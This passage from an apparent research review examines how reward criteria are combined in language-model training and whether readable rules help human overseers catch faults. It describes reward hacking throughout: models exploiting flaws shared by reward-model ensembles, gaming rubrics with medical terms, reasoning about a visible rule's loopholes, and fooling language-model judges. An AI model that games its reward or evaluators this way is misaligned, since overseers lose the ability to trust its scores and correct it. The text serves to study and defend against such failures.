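Accuracy rose above the untrained model's only when the gate was combined with separate normalization. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the number of long answers, as a reader of the rule would expect. In this case, the gate made that weight a better guide to the model's behavior.

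Normalizing each criterion separately introduces its own hidden weighting. If only one answer in 16 meets a yes/no criterion, its advantage on that criterion is nearly four times what it would be if half the answers met it. This boost is useful when the answer shows a rare skill, but an answer wrongly judged to meet the criterion gets the same boost. Fan and colleagues found a related problem when they equalized the influence of different criteria, and got better results by clipping extreme scores.

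Other results on separate normalization conflict. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a small model trained with separately normalized rewards kept its best accuracy, while one trained on their sum peaked early and then declined. The researchers attribute the difference to the rewards' unequal spread, the problem that *MO-GRPO* also addresses. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that none of four variants of separate normalization beat a single reward gated on correctness, and attributes this to the extra rewards diluting the signal for correct answers. One run became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these logs are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Still, they suggest that developers who normalize rewards separately also need to decide which reward must come first.

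### Ensembles of reward models

Instead of changing how different criteria combine, a developer can measure one quality with several reward models, called an ensemble. If $R_1, \dots, R_K$ are their scores for the same answer, the usual rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar R - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}(R_1, \dots, R_K).$$

In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues compared these rules using a larger reward model in place of human preferences. In best-of-n selection, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty almost eliminated the harm from overoptimization and improved results by up to 70%. In reward-based training, both rules reduced the harm, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

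Later that year, *Helping or Herding?* by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported less encouraging results. Ensembles worked better when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, the model being trained learned to give answers that every reward model overrated, because the reward models made similar mistakes.

An example shows why no rule for combining the scores can fix this. Suppose three reward models give a good answer 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A bad answer that exploits a flaw in only one of them might get 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3, and it loses under all three rules. If all three models share the flaw, the bad answer might get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.88, which gives it a higher mean, a higher minimum and a smaller variance than the good answer. The uncertainty penalty measures only disagreement, so it penalizes the bad answer less than the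 good one.

Rao and Callison-Burch's newer results on errors shared by prompted judges support the same conclusion. The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* indicates that using judges from different model families can still help. Before training, on 27.5% of the clinicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training with the weighted sum, this happened on about 45% of the criteria. Training had moved the model towards answers on which the two families disagree, so a judge from another family could have given an early warning. Adding that judge to the reward would help less reliably, since training would then favour answers that both judges wrongly pass.

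### Is a visible rule easier to game?

A model can learn to exploit a rule without seeing it. In ordinary reward-based training, the model is not shown the rubric or its weights, but if naming a medical term raises the reward, answers with such terms become more common. Hiding the rubric from the model therefore does not protect against the failures described so far.

One baseline in the medical study, RuscaRL, shows the model parts of the rubric during training to help it find better answers, and keeps the weighted sum as the reward. It scored 26.7 on appropriateness and 32.1 on coverage, almost the same as the model that was not shown the rubric. In this case, showing the model the criteria did no visible damage beyond what the reward had already done, but the training settings differed in other ways and the comparison covers only one small model.

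A capable model that can read the rule doesn't have to find a weakness by chance, an advantage that a small model may not show. The medical runs produced $64 \times 8 \times 300 = 153{,}600$ answers. A trick that appears in one answer in 1,000 would turn up about 150 times, often enough for training to reinforce it, but one that appears in one answer in a million would have only a 14% chance of turning up at all. A model that reads the rule and reasons about how to score highly could try that rarer trick in its first answer.

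A model that can read the rule can also work out how little it needs to do. If the weights are 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, a model that can't meet the critical criterion can see that half the reward is still available from the others. If the rule has a gate at 0.5, the model can see that a harmlessness score of 0.51 is enough to pass. A gate on the critical criterion closes the first loophole even if the model knows about it, so showing the model a well-designed rule does less harm.

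The evaluators are often a weaker point than the formula. Yu and colleagues had a language model search for ways to get undeserved credit from their trained judge, then tested the judge on answers that used those methods. The judge gave undeserved credit in 18.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% for plausible wrong answers not designed as attacks. Exact checks help against this. When a question asked which part of a power plant turns water into steam, one response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length and never named the boiler. A language-model judge gave it full credit, but a program that compared the extracted answer with the word "boiler" gave it none.

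A developer can publish a rule for overseers without putting it in the model's prompt, although it may end up in later models' training data. Because the rule is readable, the developer can also check it for loopholes before training a model against it. Deliberately flawed answers, like those of Mu and colleagues, test only for tricks that somebody thought of. A stronger test is to give a capable model the complete rule, ask it for the worst answer that still scores well, and have people read the result.

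## Do people oversee better with an interpretable rule?

A person may be able to follow every step of an interpretable rule and still miss its faults. Advocates of such rules usually assume that people who can see how a score arises will notice when it is wrong. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, for example, warns that opaque models hinder human trust and oversight. Only experiments with people can show how often they miss a rule's faults, and most of the relevant experiments used other kinds of prediction model.

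### Predicting a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its inputs and predictions. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. In each experiment everyone saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for nearly all of them, so the researchers could attribute differences between groups to how they presented the model.

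In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. On typical apartments, however, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

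The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot, so the bathrooms added \$1.05 million, more than the floor area did. The prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected it less than people who couldn't, although the coefficients showed where the error came from. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

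In a third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and no such gap appeared. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't see them, but the difference was not significant among participants who had been told about the layout.

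Reviewing answers one at a time with a weighted breakdown of each answer's scores is similar work. These results are a reason for reviewers to rate each answer before looking at the breakdown, and to have software flag unusual combinations of scores.

Auditing a whole rule is a different task from pricing apartments, and closer to what the researchers did. They noticed the large bathroom coefficient and designed an apartment to exploit it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The coefficients that hindered people pricing apartments therefore helped the researchers find a failure, though nobody measured how much.

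### Finding planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than \$50,000, and built six problems into the exercise. Six participants used an additive model with plotted curves. The other five used SHAP, which divides an opaque model's prediction among its features.

One problem imitated a common way of filling in missing data. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the eleven participants expressed suspicion, even though one question asked directly about age and income. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Three noticed another problem, that two features contained the same information about education. On average, participants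 found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Some saw plots with scrambled feature names, which made the least important features appear the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready to deploy as the others did. Only 1.9% of respondents could accurately explain the score axis on the single-feature plots. People read the additive model's plots more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's. More experienced respondents were more reluctant to deploy the model.

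Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so their results don't show whether the plots helped. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) adds such a group. The researchers recreated the age fault and asked online workers to say which models had it. Each group had 20 workers, and each worker judged 15 models for practice, with feedback, and then another 15 without it.

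| What people saw | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in an additive model | 64.4% | ± 7.2 |
| SHAP contributions | 67.4% | ± 11.5 |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | ± 5.2 |

This is good evidence that a visible breakdown can help people find a fault. But the workers learned from the practice round which fault to look for, and someone overseeing a new rule doesn't get that training.

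The breakdown did not help workers judge whether raising one feature would raise the prediction. Workers who saw the additive model's contributions answered correctly 45.7% of the time, compared with 48.6% for workers who saw no explanation. This is probably because a contribution shows the curve's height at the current score, not its slope. For example, a harmlessness term can add 0.3 to an answer's result even when raising the harmlessness score slightly would lower that result. An overseer therefore needs to see the whole curve, with the answer's position marked on it.

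People may also ignore the breakdown. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people relied mainly on the predictions when they tried to identify defective models, even when they could see how much each feature had contributed. Overseers who do the same would probably miss a faulty weight that hardly changes the results for ordinary answers.

### Inspecting rewards and evaluator scores

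Studies of game-playing agents are more relevant to combination rules, because an agent's reward can also be a sum of named parts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people who saw bars for each part of the reward understood the agent significantly better. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that a similar display helped people judge an agent's priorities. Neither result shows that people would notice if those priorities were wrong.

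In *Evalet*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find problems in a language-model judge's evaluations. Ten practitioners reviewed the judge's evaluations of horror stories and advertisements. One version of the interface showed them an overall score and a written justification for each text, while the other showed a verdict and a short reason for each relevant fragment. The overall score was the share of fragments with a positive verdict.

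In 15 minutes, participants listed an average of 3.40 problems with the evaluations when they had fragment verdicts and 2.30 when they had overall justifications (p = 0.04). They said short fragments were easier to check and to compare across texts. One participant admitted to moving on from any text that scored 100% if the one-line summary seemed to make sense.

Participants also tried to correct two problems the researchers had pointed out. On the advertisements, their corrections worked in 77.0% of test cases with fragment verdicts and 72.7% with overall justifications. On the horror stories, they worked in 24.9% with fragment verdicts and 37.7% with overall justifications. Each figure comes from only five people. The researchers think fragment verdicts did worse on the stories because participants had to use whole fragments as examples when only a phrase was relevant.

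The study supports showing people separate judgements, but it didn't test whether they benefit from seeing weights, because every fragment counted equally. The listed problems were places where participants disagreed with the judge or found it inconsistent, and without a set of known faults to compare them with, nobody can tell how many of these objections were right or how many faults everyone missed.

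*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Three annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded answers before seeing the automated rubrics and scores. They then rated 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, although those scores correlated at only 0.54 with their own. Many different grades may have been defensible, or the annotators may have given the automated scores too much credit. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this tendency the rubber-stamp effect. It reports that people who see a model's judgement before making their own tend to conform to it even when it is wrong, and it suggests rewarding annotators for finding errors. Including a few deliberately wrong scores would have helped to separate the two explanations.

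Two other papers also leave untested whether seeing a combination rule's weights helps people find a fault planted in it. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a trial in which 81 students were told how an automated grader worked and 74 were not, but the trial surveyed their perceptions of the grader. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how seeing a record of another system's procedure affects an overseer's decisions, but its overseers were language models.

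### What an institution can do with a visible rule

One benefit of a visible rule, even if no reader spots a fault in it, is that an organisation can record who chose each number, when and why. For example, a safety team might set the minimum harmlessness score and a product team the weight on clarity. A manager's sign-off on an opaque rule covers only the rule as a whole, so it doesn't show who decided that clarity could outweigh harm.

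The recorded scores help reviewers find the cause of an incident. If a harmful answer got through with a harmlessness score of 0.2, the evaluator detected the problem but other scores outweighed it, so the priorities set by the weights need review. If the same answer scored 0.9, the evaluator missed the problem. Reviewers can also use the stored scores to recompute past decisions under different weights without rerunning the evaluators.

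People outside the organisation can challenge a published priority even if they have no access to the evaluators. A doctor can argue that a medical assistant should never trade safety for clarity, and the developer has to defend the number or change it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that policymakers may want assurance that a model used in judicial decisions doesn't rely on race. Domain experts can also make changes themselves. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of an additive model, and seven data scientists tried it.

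Software can check a rule against a written requirement. For example, a developer might require that no answer with a harmlessness score of 0.1 or less ever beats an answer that scores at least 0.6 on everything. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.3 for clarity, the best answer that should lose gets

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.82,$$

and the worst answer that should win gets 0.60, so the rule fails. A gate at 0.5 would pass the check for every possible combination of scores. With holistic scoring, a tester can only try examples. A program could run the same check on a small neural network that combines the scores, so this benefit comes from having an explicit function of a few scores, whether or not people can read it.

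### The case for validation

A critic could accept all of this and still prefer an opaque rule. The purpose of oversight is to stop bad answers, and a developer can measure how well a rule does that by comparing its decisions with human labels that weren't used to fit it. If an opaque rule makes fewer serious errors on this test, choosing the readable one means accepting known harm in the hope that someone will notice a problem.

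Suppose 1,000 of a model's answers are harmful, and that a readable rule misses 20% of them while an opaque one misses 10%. The readable rule then lets through 100 more harmful answers. Suppose also that it has a fault whose repair would cut its miss rate to 5%, and that an overseer who reads the rule finds and repairs the fault with probability $q$. The expected miss rate is

$$0.20(1-q) + 0.05q = 0.20 - 0.15q,$$

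which is below 10% only if $q$ is above two thirds. In Kaur and colleagues' study, four of eleven people noticed the spike at age 38. Three independent readers with that chance of success would find the fault 74% of the time, but readers with similar training may well overlook the same things.

A developer who reads the weights and finds them sensible may skip the validation that would have exposed a bad evaluator. Kaur (2024) reports that several studies have found both practitioners and lay users misusing and over-trusting interpretability tools.

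Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, provide direct evidence that validation helps. Eleven practitioners chose between reward functions for an agent in a small simulated world, either by reading the functions alone or with an added score for agreement with a person's rankings. If there are no ties, the added score is

$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked differently}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

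so a value of 0.6 means that the function and the person agree on 80% of pairs. The score raised the rate at which participants chose functions that trained successful agents by 41%, and it reduced their reported workload. Since they could still read the functions, this supports adding validation to a readable rule. It doesn't show that people would do as well without the rule.

Opaque models can also be inspected. Christian and Kirk (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open-source reward models score every possible one-token reply to prompts about values. They found that the models overvalued common tokens and that prompt wording strongly affected the scores.

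Validation works best when human labels are reliable. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), annotators who had the correct answers graded 450 responses without seeing an automated judge's verdicts. They disagreed with the judge on 31, including 22 of the 225 that the judge had passed. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a study of a release gate, two people gave the same verdict on 83.3% of 60 cases. They would have agreed on about 74% by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.359, where 1 is perfect. The judge's corrected agreement was 0.444 with one person and 0.149 with the other, so whether it looked acceptable would have depended on whose labels the developer used.

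To use limited labelling time more efficiently, a developer can collect more human ratings for the types of case where the judge's ratings predict them poorly, as Kim (2026) proposes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. But even a well-designed sample covers only existing answers, and a model trained against the rule will learn to write different ones. The critic's argument is also weak when the accuracy gap is as small as the one Sprejer and colleagues measured, because a developer can then validate the readable rule and lose almost no accuracy.

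### An experiment that could decide it

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two existing experimental designs that suit this question. One compares people who see a faulty model's explanations with people who see only its predictions. The other shows people two models that perform about equally well in validation, only one of which is faulty. An experiment on combination rules could use both designs, with participants who review evaluators for a living and don't know which fault to expect.

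One group would see the answers and their combined scores. A second would also see each evaluator's score, and a third would see the weights as well. The second group is necessary because *Evalet* suggests that separate judgements are helpful on their own. The rule should have about ten evaluators and rounded combined scores, because with only three evaluators and exact scores, a participant could work out the weights from three answers by solving linear equations.

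| Planted fault | Can the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness has a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2 | Yes |
| Two evaluators with different names measure the same thing | Only if the reader suspects the overlap |
| The harmlessness evaluator ignores dangerous medical advice | No |
| None | There is nothing to find |

If readability helps, the third group should find the first fault more often than the second group. The medical fault tests for false reassurance, because the weights look sensible but the danger is in the evaluator. If people who see the weights find that fault less often, the critic is right about false reassurance. The faultless rules measure false alarms, since a participant who objects to every rule would find every fault.

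If each person inspects one rule, the experiment needs about 97 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the discovery rate from 40% to 60%.

To compare speed, the researchers should measure the share of each group that has found the fault after each minute, not the average time among those who found it. If 50 of 100 people with the weights find the fault in an average of ten minutes, and 10 of 100 people without them find it in an average of five, comparing the averages would make hiding the weights look better.

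A version of this experiment could also run during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested automated detectors on six training runs in which the judge had a planted bias, such as favoring self-praise, and the researchers knew roughly when the model had begun to exploit it. The detectors did not have access to the breakdown of the reward into parts. People could monitor the same runs with or without that breakdown, and the experiment would measure how many training steps pass before they raise the alarm.

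To test the critic's main claim, a final group would oversee a more accurate opaque rule with a full validation report, while another group would oversee the readable rule with an equally full report. Both groups could repair their rule or refuse to release it. The researchers would count how many harmful answers each group let through and how many good ones it blocked.
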